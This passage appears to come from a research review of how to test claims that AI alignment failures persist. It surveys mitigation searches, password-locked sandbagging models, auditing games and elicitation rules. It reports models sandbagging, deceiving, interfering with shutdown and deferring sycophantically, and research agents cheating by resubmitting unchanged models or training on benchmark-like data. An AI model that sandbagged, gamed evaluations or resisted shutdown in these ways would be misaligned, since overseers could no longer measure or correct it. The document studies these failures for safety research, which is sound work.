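*Emergent Unfaithfulness* measures whether models report what a document says when they disagree with it. Each document comes in two versions, which differ only in whether the central claim fits the model's beliefs. The researchers tried to mitigate the failure in fifteen models by putting one instruction to be faithful before every prompt. The median gain in faithfulness was 5.8 percentage points across 90 combinations of model and subject area, and 8.8 points across the models' overall scores. GPT-4o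 gained 17.5 points. With the instruction, only five of the fifteen models were faithful more than 93% of the time, and another five became less faithful.

One of those five was Gemma-3 12B, whose faithfulness fell by 26.3 points on documents about sensitive social topics. The drop was caused by the instruction's wording. Gemma had often restated a claim accurately and then added a clearly separate disclaimer, which the study counts as faithful. The instruction banned adding any "knowledge, opinion, or judgment", which ruled out these disclaimers too.

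This search shows at most that this particular instruction leaves most of the fifteen models below 93% and makes a third of them worse. The paper goes further and treats the result as confirmation that the failure comes from training. It has better evidence for that elsewhere, since the gap between the two versions of a document grew from 4.2 to 31.2 points when one model, Tulu-3 70B, went through preference training. But a prompt may still fix a failure that comes from training. The Gemma result suggests that the next prompt to try is one that allows separate disclaimers.

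*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* describes a somewhat wider search. The study tested four levels of prompt, including a general instruction to make no assumptions, a more specific one, and worked examples, on questions that the given preferences do not settle. None reliably taught the models when to answer and when to abstain. Letting the models write and run code removed the errors that long inputs had caused on answerable questions. But when a comparison of bundles had no answer, the programs were wrong every time, because the models had written their unstated assumption into the code. The study therefore supports only the claim that no tested prompt works for all four models on all the tasks.

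Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested assistants that keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. Such an assistant can bring irrelevant personal facts into an answer, or agree with the user's stored opinions when it should answer objectively. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for the first problem and 97.8% for the second, counting a case as failed if any of three answers failed.

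To check whether their own system prompt was responsible, they tried two others on 50 samples per category. GPT-5.2 wrongly deferred to stored opinions in 58% of cases under all three prompts, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in every case. The two alternatives were general-purpose prompts in the style of Claude's and Gemini's and were not written to fix the problem, so this doesn't count as a failed mitigation. The test shows only that the failure does not depend on one company's style of system prompt.

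In a separate search for a mitigation, Pulipaka and colleagues gave five models four alternative sets of instructions about memory. One encouraged using memories everywhere, and another told the model to ignore them by default. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a third after reading the grading rubrics, and an automatic optimiser called GEPA produced the fourth. GEPA's prompt struck the best balance between avoiding failures and keeping useful memories, but the benefit came mostly from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other three models still deferred to the user very often, so none of the four prompts fixed the failure in them. However, all five models received the same optimised prompt, and Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that each model may need its own.

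Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to argue six models out of correct answers over up to four rounds. As a defence, they tried either a system prompt telling the model to hold on to correct answers when it met persuasive arguments, or fine-tuning each model on 400 cases in which it had given way. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model kept its correct answer. In the last two columns, the models also had to state their confidence.

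| Model | No defence | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Prompt, stating confidence | Fine-tuning, stating confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 | 90.3 | 98.7 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 | 34.4 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 | 14.4 | 30.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 | 71.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 | 20.5 | 17.1 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 | 40.4 | 33.9 |

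A team that only fine-tuned Llama 3.3-70B would have found almost no improvement, but a short instruction tripled the model's resistance to persuasion. In three of the six models, which defence worked better depended on whether the model had to state its confidence, so the study does not support a general ranking of prompts and fine-tuning. It does show that one prompt and one training recipe each left several models easy to persuade. The differences between models are also hard to interpret, because GPT-4o-mini was fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service, while the others were trained by adjusting a small set of added weights.

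### Automatic prompt optimisation

Prompt optimisers replace the handful of hand-written attempts with a loop. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* describes one, called RPT, in which one language model improves the prompt of another. It works as follows:

1. The researchers divide the tasks into three sets. For a mathematics benchmark these held 123, 123 and 122 problems.
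2. The target model answers every task in the first set using the current prompt, and a program scores the answers.
3. A critic model reads each wrong answer beside the correct one and writes up to three diagnoses. Another step groups the diagnoses into recurring types of error and drops the small groups.
4. The optimiser model reads this report, together with the reports from all earlier rounds, and either revises the prompt or stops.
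5. When the loop ends, the researchers keep whichever prompt scored best on the second set. This is often not the last one, because prompts kept growing during the search while scores levelled off or fluctuated.
6. They measure the chosen prompt once on the third set, the held-out set, which played no part in the search.

With GPT-5 as the optimiser and GPT-4.1 as the target, RPT raised held-out scores from 55.5 to 68.4 on questions that require combining facts from several passages, from 58.1 to 70.5 on mathematics, and from 72.3 to 84.0 on financial calculations. With the smaller GPT-5-mini as the optimiser, RPT raised the financial score only to 74.0, while a rival method, ACE, reached 85.0. A team that tried only RPT with GPT-5-mini might have wrongly concluded that prompting hardly helps on that task.

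The starting prompt mattered too. On the mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 scored 40.6 with GEPA's starting prompt and 58.1 with RPT's. That 17.5-point difference is larger than the gain any optimiser achieved on those problems. GEPA's best result was 46.9, well below RPT's starting score. A null result from one run of one optimiser is therefore weak evidence about prompts in general, even if the run tested many prompts.

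The errors that survived the most rounds of revision differed by task. In mathematics, they were mistakes in arithmetic and algebra, misread problems and misused definitions. In the financial tasks, they included choosing the wrong formula and misapplying timing conventions. In questions that drew on several passages, they included failures to connect the facts, as well as answers that copied too much or too little of the text.

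The researchers conclude that the most persistent errors are deep, task-specific failures of reasoning, and that prompting alone may not overcome some of them. The description of the errors fits mathematics and finance better than the questions about passages, where several persistent errors concerned the form of the answer. The claim about prompting is a reasonable guess, but a type of error that had become much rarer could still look persistent on this measure. The evidence also comes from only one target model on three reasoning tasks, none of which tests for an unwanted behaviour such as deception.

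### Automated search over training methods

Searching over training methods takes more work, because each attempt produces a new model that someone has to evaluate. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the most thorough automated search of this kind in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures, one at a time, in small open models.

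| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model to be fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth for the user's stated belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in a disguised form | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
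| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people of different groups | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
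| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B |

Four agents surveyed the published literature before each search, and then five research agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the results so far, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing its results. A monitoring model checked the code, and the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the new model, and the agent posted the result for the others to build on. The agents could not use benchmark data for training or copy a stronger model's answers.

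Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the search. For benchmark b, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (1 − baseline_b)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of zero. This discourages fixes that work on only one version of the failure.

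The search made progress on all ten failures, and the highest-scoring method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then ran audits in which one model generated scenarios to provoke the failure and judged the replies. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

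For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero while passing the check on general abilities.

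The humans could not test and improve their ideas, however, while the agents' best method scored highest of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. In a second comparison, 30 searches that began from a human idea did about as well as 30 that did not. Both groups of agents began by reading human research, so this result doesn't show that human ideas are worthless. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method were both based on training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure.

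The team's choice of targets is the main limit on using the study to judge persistence claims. Each failure needed good public benchmarks, and the team used a model only if it already behaved well at least 5% of the time on each benchmark. The team reasoned that a model below that level might lack the ability to do better. This is sensible for measuring progress, but it excludes the cases where a persistence claim would be most plausible. Most of the work also used models of two to seven billion parameters, and nobody tested whether the improvements last through further training on other tasks.

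Some evidence comes from a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which raised that version's audit score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The search directly targeted the audit, so the result is weaker evidence about unseen tests.

The agents also sometimes cheated. A review of 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39, mostly resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Ten involved training data made to resemble a benchmark. None of the 39 became a reported result, but people could catch them because the goal was a number and the rules were explicit. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that much alignment research is too hard to supervise for people to catch problems this way. Automated work could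 then contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. A search for mitigations runs the same risk when there is no trustworthy way to measure the failure.

### What cheap search does to older claims

Chen and colleagues estimate that one research agent costs about $4 an hour in model usage. At that price, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the cost of graphics processors. A prompt optimiser usually needs no training. So if a paper reports trying four prompts by hand, almost any laboratory could now run a much larger search within a week.

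This changes the meaning of any persistence claim that states its search budget, B, in money or time. In 2023, $1,000 bought a few days of a researcher's attention, but by late 2026 it buys hundreds of trained and tested models. The claim that no mitigation that costs under $1,000 to find will fix the failure is therefore much stronger than it was, and a few hand-written prompts no longer come close to supporting it. A claim that lists the exact prompts keeps the same meaning over time.

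Hand-written attempts are still useful because they show what an ordinary user would try first. People who deploy the model need to know if the obvious instruction doesn't work or, as with Gemma, makes the failure worse.

Automated search does not eliminate every failure. RPT's best mathematics prompt still left GPT-4.1 about 30 points short of a perfect score. In Chen and colleagues' component tests, the complete system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap on sycophancy. Whether sycophancy "survived" those searches depends on the threshold used in the claim.

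A failed automated search can be better evidence that a model failure persists than a few failed prompts, but it tries fewer distinct approaches than the number of attempts suggests. The agents tended to settle on one family of methods for each failure. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. If these searches had found nothing, they would have been strong evidence against one approach but weak evidence against the rest. Extra searches that accepted only novel proposals did as well or better on the benchmarks, so the agents could have tried more varied methods without lowering the score.

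### Fixed tests and adaptive ones

A search can fail when it does not adapt to its target, as research on image classifiers shows. Small changes to an image, often invisible to people, can make a classifier mislabel it. From about 2014, researchers proposed many defences. They typically ran a standard set of attacks, found that most failed, and reported that the classifier was robust. A robustness claim has the same negative form as a persistence claim, since it means that no change within a given size limit will produce an error.

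Most of these attacks relied on the gradient, which shows how the classifier's error would respond to a small change in each pixel. The simplest attack takes one step of size ε in the direction that increases the error L:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

A gradient-based attack fails if a defence makes the gradient useless, even though damaging changes to the input still exist. For example, if a defence rounds off the pixel values, the model's output stays constant under tiny changes except at certain points, where it jumps. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so the attacker can't use it to decide how to change the input.

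Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), examined nine defences from a single leading conference and found that seven depended on this effect. They designed attacks for each type of defence. Where a step such as rounding blocked the gradient, they ran the real defence forwards but used a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. Where a defence changed the image randomly, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. These attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

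Later authors knew this and often tried to design adaptive attacks against their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry defeated all thirteen of the newer defences they examined, most of which had already been evaluated with adaptive attacks. No single attack worked against every defence. The thirteen were chosen to teach lessons rather than at random, so the result doesn't estimate how often defences fail. It does show that a search described as adaptive can still be too weak, particularly when the people running it would prefer to find nothing.

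For a persistence claim, the corresponding mistake is to try a standard list of prompts without looking at why each one failed. An adaptive searcher reads the failed answers and designs the next mitigation to address them. In the shutdown test, for example, Google DeepMind's researchers read Gemini's reasoning and rewrote the instruction to address the confusions they found. RPT's diagnoses automate part of this process. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* explains why the instruction backfired on Gemma but reports no second instruction based on that explanation.

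Finding a mitigation may be harder than breaking an image defence. An attacker needs only one altered image that fools the classifier, and can check success at once, whereas a mitigation has to lower a failure rate over a whole set of tasks without unacceptable side effects. The poor record of image defences therefore does not imply that claims that a failure persists will fail as often.

The precedent also applies to mitigations. Saying that a fix works means claiming that the failure no longer appears, so the fix needs tests designed to defeat it. Chen and colleagues' audits partly meet this need, since the auditor invents new scenarios. But its instructions, as they describe them, specify the failure to look for and don't mention the method used to train it away. An auditor who knew the method could target whatever the method had left out.

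### When a fix is spurious

Only a genuine fix refutes the claim that a failure persists, and a search that tests hundreds of candidate mitigations will turn up some that merely look genuine. One kind suppresses the symptom that the test measures. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* gives a clear example. Models had to match two groups of agents so that no pair would want to switch partners, under a strict rule that some problems cannot satisfy. When told that it could return an empty answer if no solution existed, GPT-5.2 correctly handled 97% of the impossible problems with 30 agents, up from 83%. But it solved none of the solvable ones, and on 93% of those it returned no valid matching. The instruction apparently did little to help it tell which problems were impossible.

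The same option worked well on another problem, in which ten agents trade houses. GPT-5.2's score rose from 20% to 80% on impossible cases and from 77% to 100% on solvable ones. The option would look successful on both problems if we looked only at the impossible cases, so we need the solvable cases to see the difference.

In the persuasion experiments by Huang and colleagues, the arguments always pushed the model away from a correct answer, so a model that never changed its answer would score 100%. GPT-4o-mini's 98.6% after fine-tuning may reflect better judgement or just a tendency to keep its first answer. Distinguishing the two would require cases in which the model starts out wrong and the user is right.

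Optimisation can also fit a prompt to the way a benchmark is marked. RPT's final prompt for the questions over several passages contains detailed rules about copying the shortest exact phrase and dropping words such as "about" before a number. These rules probably helped the answers match the official ones, so some of the 12.9-point gain may not come from better reasoning.

Another kind of spurious fix removes the failure by damaging something useful. Pulipaka and colleagues tried giving the model only memories whose text closely resembled the question. At the strictest setting, irrelevant personal facts disappeared from the answers, and deference to the user's opinions fell from 88% to 14%. But failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, so the assistant did about as well as one with no memory would have.

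A coarse check can easily miss this kind of damage. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but their tests were small and could only detect drops of roughly 11 to 13 points or more. Instruction-following fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. They acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that abilities are unchanged. Several of these fixes might be unacceptable to a company whose product depends on the model following instructions.

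A fix can also work on the tasks used to find it and fail elsewhere. When the agents optimised against one benchmark, the result did not generalise, so the main experiments used several. A held-out set is a stronger test of generalisation the more it differs from the tasks used to find the fix. For prompt injection, the agents trained against one style of test and then faced another, in which the model used tools. For power seeking, the held-out set used other games from the same benchmark, which is an easier test. In both cases the team deliberately chose held-out tests with the same underlying mechanism as the training tests. A model that no longer lies under pressure may therefore still lie when instructed to, which counts as a separate failure in the study.

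Someone defending a persistence claim can also abuse these criteria. Almost any change to a model makes something slightly worse, so a defender who looks hard enough can call every fix spurious. Researchers can guard against this by stating which side effects are acceptable and choosing the held-out tasks before the search begins. If a mitigation then meets those terms, the persistence claim is false, even if the defender later thinks of a test that the mitigation would fail.

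## How can the search itself be tested?

Researchers can agree in advance on what counts as a fix and still use a search that can't find one. They can check for this with a positive control, a case in which they know a working fix exists. They plant a failure in a model together with a fix, hide the fix from the searchers, and measure how often the searchers find it. If a search misses most of the planted fixes, its failure to find one in an ordinary model is only weak evidence that none exists.

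*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares such models to laboratory mice with induced diseases, which medical researchers use to test treatments before giving them to people. Most of the controls built so far hide a skill, so they are most directly relevant to inability claims, but the same logic applies to persistence claims.

### Locks with a known password

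Greenblatt and colleagues built their controls by training models to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. They collected answers to each practice problem from a strong model and a weak one. In the training data, the strong answer followed the problem when the password stood before and after it, and the weak answer followed the problem when the password was missing:

D_lock = {(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer to x)}

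The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The researchers inserted some other phrase in 80% of the weak examples, so the model had to learn that only this sentence called for strong performance. The trained model performs like the strong model with the password and like the weak one without it. Anyone who has the password can therefore confirm that the skill is still there, which is normally impossible when a model does badly on a test.

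The searchers had to recover the skill without the password. They mostly used supervised fine-tuning on correct demonstrations, with problems that were not in the lock's training data.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Good demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Often one |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Often one |
| Explaining what is wrong with a piece of code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Few, but recovery stayed incomplete |
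| Multiple choice (MMLU, a test of general knowledge) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | A few hundred |

Multiple choice probably needs more demonstrations because each one contains so little information. A letter chosen from four options carries at most two bits, while a worked solution shows the model a whole way of responding. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, even when each area had its own password, although on MMLU this effect varied by subject.

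Fine-tuning worked less well without good demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, which were often wrong. The locked models then performed better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password, and adding more demonstrations did not eliminate the difference. The researchers note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, so those tests may have had the same weakness.

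They also tried reinforcement learning, which requires someone who can mark the answers but not someone who can demonstrate the task. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers, trained on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the skill in writing and explaining code. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a very weak mathematician and seldom produced a correct answer for the training to reward. Models locked to produce random text gave even fewer answers worth rewarding.

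Methods differ in how often they find a skill the model has, and that rate also depends on the materials the searchers have. A null result is good evidence that a model of this kind lacks the skill if it follows fine-tuning on expert demonstrations, but not if it follows reinforcement learning from a very poor starting point.

A search can also succeed on a control because the lock is easy to break. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on the *weak* model's answers, which contained none of the hidden skill, performance still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The gain was small compared with that from good demonstrations. They also made no special effort to protect the locks against clever prompts, so they advise against using these models to test searches over prompts.

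### How a verdict against steering fell

A control can also test a claim that a method does not work. For example, Hofstätter and colleagues concluded that activation steering fails to recover hidden skills. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) revisit that conclusion in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*.

Their method starts from the activation h, the list of numbers that a layer of the network passes on. They record activations while the model answers honestly and while it underperforms, average each set, and take the direction v from one average to the other, scaled to length one. The product hᵀv is the activation's coordinate along that direction. Ordinary steering adds a fixed vector to h, which shifts the coordinate by a fixed amount from wherever it happens to be. Reference-grafting removes the current coordinate and writes in the average honest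 one, t*:

h → h − (hᵀv)v + t*v

The same t* goes in for every question, so the edit cannot smuggle in any answers.

The difference matters because the lock has a threshold. In the model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the coordinate was about −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. As Le and colleagues moved it from the locked value to the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low at first, rose steeply about 61% of the way along, near +31, and then levelled off. Adding a vector that shifts the coordinate by 40 from its locked value would leave it at about +12. A researcher who tried this would see almost no improvement and might well conclude that the direction was useless. A larger addition could presumably cross the threshold, but the results at 40 would give the researcher no reason to try one.

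Setting the coordinate to zero, another common form of steering, also often recovers only part of the lost performance. It recovered 34% on average in this model and 6% in the larger Qwen2.5-32B. It worked in models whose honest coordinate happened to be near zero.

The choice of layers mattered too. Le and colleagues used an automatic search to pick five layers. In a locked Llama-3-8B, grafting at these five recovered all of the lost performance. Five random layers recovered 74%, and editing every candidate layer recovered only 45%.

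Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting closed 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. Edits along a random direction closed at most 1% of the gap, so an arbitrary edit was not enough to unlock these models.

Le and colleagues had built those eleven locks themselves, so they repeated the test on models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. They recovered 99% and 94% on two versions of Mistral-7B but only 44% on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 99% when they had locked Gemma-2-9B themselves. The method's success rate on the same underlying model thus differed greatly depending on who had built the lock.

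The earlier conclusion also covered writing code, where the evidence against it is weaker. Grafting recovered 92% or more in three models specialised for code but 39% in a general model, and the team had locked all four itself.

The method fails on circuit-broken models, which have had further training that disrupts their internal activations whenever the password is missing. Grafting recovered −11% in the team's own version, which means it made the model slightly worse, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The model still had the skill, since its accuracy with the password was within four points of the original model's. A tester without the password would have seen several good methods fail and could easily have concluded that the model lacked the skill.

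The scoring method nearly hid the failure on the released circuit-broken model. Grafting appeared to recover 89% when the researchers compared only the probabilities of the answer letters. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and coherent recovery was 35%.

In their successful experiments, Le and colleagues used the password to record the honest activations, which Greenblatt and colleagues had forbidden their searchers to do. The results refute the claim that steering cannot recover these skills, because they show that an effective edit exists, but they don't show that an auditor without the password would find it. When the team estimated the steering direction without the password in one small model, recovery fell to about 28%. Le and colleagues accept that obtaining an honest reference is the hard part.

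*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) later tested fine-tuning on released password-locked Mistral models, without using the password. Fine-tuning all the weights brought accuracy to 28% on one model and 18% on the other, while five worked examples in the prompt brought it to 58% and 51%. This reverses the ranking of the two methods in the earlier studies. The small number of demonstrations may explain the difference, because the main experiments used four, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for the same multiple-choice format. A published hit rate for fine-tuning is therefore of limited use to a team that plans to run it differently.

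### Searchers who do not know what is planted

Researchers who build a lock and then open it have an advantage over a real tester, because they know that there is something to find and roughly where it is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage at the UK AI Security Institute by splitting the work between two teams. One team prepared five models, two locked and three normal. The other team had to identify which were locked. It had 160 person-hours in which it could not train the models, then 80 in which it could.

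In the first stage, the searchers classified only one of the five models correctly. They decided that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", one of the two locked models. Cedar imitated a real weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. Prompts meant to bring out hidden skill also improved it less than they improved some normal models.

In the second stage, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration exposed Cedar, one of the two locked models, but the searchers still classified only two of the five models correctly. The other locked model, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and the searchers ran out of time before they could train it on a demonstration of one. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. Training on one demonstration recovered the hidden skill in both locked models, but the searchers caught only one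 of them during the game. A control that tested the method without the deadline would therefore have overstated their hit rate.

The three normal models served as negative controls, with nothing hidden to find, but some of them improved too. A single demonstration raised one normal model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points. It also raised most models to nearly 100% at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the winning moves. Even Oak's improvement went beyond recovering a hidden skill, since the password raised its score by only 13 points. Without the normal models, a tester might have taken every improvement for a hidden skill. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team of searchers and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate a reliable hit rate.

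### From a hit rate to a belief

Suppose a team knows its search's hit rate and has 200 failures that look alike, 100 of which have a fix within the search's reach. If the search finds 90% of those fixes and never mistakes a useless change for a fix, it will produce 110 null results, 10 from fixes it missed and 100 from failures with no fix within reach. A fix within reach therefore exists for about 9% of the null results. If the search finds only half of the fixes, it will produce 150 null results, and such a fix will exist for 50 of them, or 33%.

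In general, if π is the probability that a fix exists before the search and s is the hit rate, Bayes' rule gives

P(fix exists | search found nothing) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)]

| Hit rate on controls | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 44% | 76% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 2% | 9% | 29% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 1% | 4% |

The top row shows why the failure of a few hand-written prompts is weak evidence that no fix exists. If such prompts would find an existing fix one time in five, their failure lowers the probability of a fix only from 50% to 44%. The result also depends on the starting probability. A reader impressed by how quickly outsiders stopped models from interfering with shutdown might start at 80%, and would still give a fix a 29% chance after a search with a 90% hit rate had failed.

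False alarms also weaken a null result. Suppose the 90% search also reports a fix for half of the failures that have none. Those failures then produce only 50 null results, so 10 of the search's 60 null results, or 17%, come from failures that can be fixed. This is another reason to run negative controls.

The calculation's reliability depends on how closely the control matches the real search. The searchers need the same time, access, tools and skill in both, and they should not know which cases are controls, or they may try harder on those. If a laboratory assigns its best engineers to the planted failures and a less skilled one to the real failure, the s it measures does not apply to the real search.

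### Are real fixes as easy to find as planted ones?

Using the control's hit rate in the formula assumes that real fixes are as easy to find as planted ones. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody has found the real fixes that matter. Researchers can test it indirectly by planting failures in different ways and comparing the hit rates, which vary a great deal.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery and secret political loyalties, in 56 models and set an AI agent to identify them. The agent searched for behaviours rather than mitigations, but its hit rate likewise measures how often a search finds something known to be there. It investigated each model 16 times, with up to ten guesses per run. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

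Results for individual behaviours differ widely from these averages. Using ordinary chat, the agent recognised a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a planted habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. If a behaviour was as likely to be present as absent before a search found nothing, the first rate would leave a 6% chance that it is present, and the second would leave 42%. The choice of which planted behaviour to use as a control therefore matters more here than the choice of tool.

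How Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour also mattered. They trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations that showed it. The best tool brought the agent's success rate to 87% on one group of document-trained models but helped only modestly on conversation-trained models. Several tools that did well on the easier models made the agent worse on the harder ones, so a team that tuned its search on easy controls could end up with a worse search.

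This variation also limits what a second search can add. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a fix exists, and the search has a 50% chance of finding any given fix. Two independent null results then lower the probability that a fix exists to 20%. If instead the search always finds half of the fixes and never finds the other half, repeating it adds nothing, and the probability stays at 33%, where the first null result left it. The *AuditBench* results lie between these extremes, so after a null result, a different kind of search is usually more informative than another run of the same one.

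Evidence from locked models supports this. Greenblatt and colleagues worried that fine-tuning produces only shallow locks, so they trained some very small models from scratch with the lock in place. These needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though the number was still small. Planted skills may also be unusually easy to recover because the model has just practised them in training. A skill that a model learned incidentally and never uses could be harder to recover.

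Le and colleagues found that grafting worked both on models told to underperform and on models fine-tuned to do so, when they fitted a direction to each kind. But a direction fitted to the prompted models recovered roughly nothing from the fine-tuned ones. They also tested a more natural case, in which reinforcement learning had taught models to do badly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. Grafting recovered 95% to 101% in three model families when the models chose a single answer letter, but it failed in three of the four usable runs when the models wrote their answers freely.

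Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that success on easy controls proves little. Researchers have now trained some models to resist recovery.

Most of this evidence suggests that the hit rate on planted failures is too optimistic, but it could also be too pessimistic. Taylor and colleagues note that a model which sandbags for reasons of its own might reveal this in its written reasoning, which their locked models could not do. It is sensible to run several kinds of control and report a separate hit rate for each. For example, a search might find 90% of one kind and 30% of another, with nobody knowing which kind the real failure resembles. If the chance that a fix exists was 50% before the search, a null result lowers it to somewhere between 9% and 41%.

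Teams could also test the search on natural failures that other people have already learned to fix. For example, a team could withhold Google DeepMind's shutdown instruction and ask its searchers to stop o4-mini from interfering with shutdown. If they found only the Palisade wording that left some interference, the search would have missed the known fix. This control needs no artificial lock, but an AI searcher may have read the published fix in training. The control is also likely to overstate how well the search works, because a fix that someone has already found is probably easier to find than one that nobody has.

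## How much elicitation is enough before a capability counts as absent?

Controls show how often a search finds a skill that is there, but someone testing an ordinary model still has to decide when to stop looking. Another week of work might get a failing model to succeed, so every report that a capability is absent depends on where the testers stopped, whether or not they disclose it.

### METR's stopping rule

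In 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published example guidelines for deciding how much elicitation is enough. It wanted a score that reflects what a model could do after a moderate amount of extra work, without requiring testers to do all of that work. Testers therefore examine why the model fails and judge which failures would be easy to fix.

The procedure needs a development set, on which the testers may experiment freely, and a separate test set for the final measurement. It goes as follows:

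1. Give the model at least basic training in following instructions, using tools and pursuing a goal, and put it in the best available scaffold. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, use the one that scores highest.
2. Run the model on the development set, read the failed runs and sort the failures by cause.
3. Fix the most important causes and run it again. Stop when no easily fixed failure remains and the testers have worked on every major type. They may also stop after dealing with the five biggest causes if new ones keep appearing.
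4. Run the test set and treat each failure there according to its type.
5. Look for warning signs, such as a much higher score on the development set than on the test set, and explain in a report why each unsuccessful run failed.

| Type of failure | What defines it | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix removes it on nearly every kind of task | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it and rerun, patch the run and continue, or count the run as a success |
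| Real | It has no obvious fix, and the model may not be able to learn the skill easily | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure, after an honest attempt to fix it on the development set |
| Trade-off | It has an easy fix on this task, but the fix may cause trouble on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development set and leave whatever remains |

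Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 test runs. Of the 60 failures, 30 are spurious, 20 are trade-offs and 10 are real. The testers would report a score of up to 70%, or 90% if they also patched the trade-offs. Counting failed runs as successes in this way is the cautious choice for anyone who wants to claim that the model can't do something, because it makes them less likely to underestimate the model.

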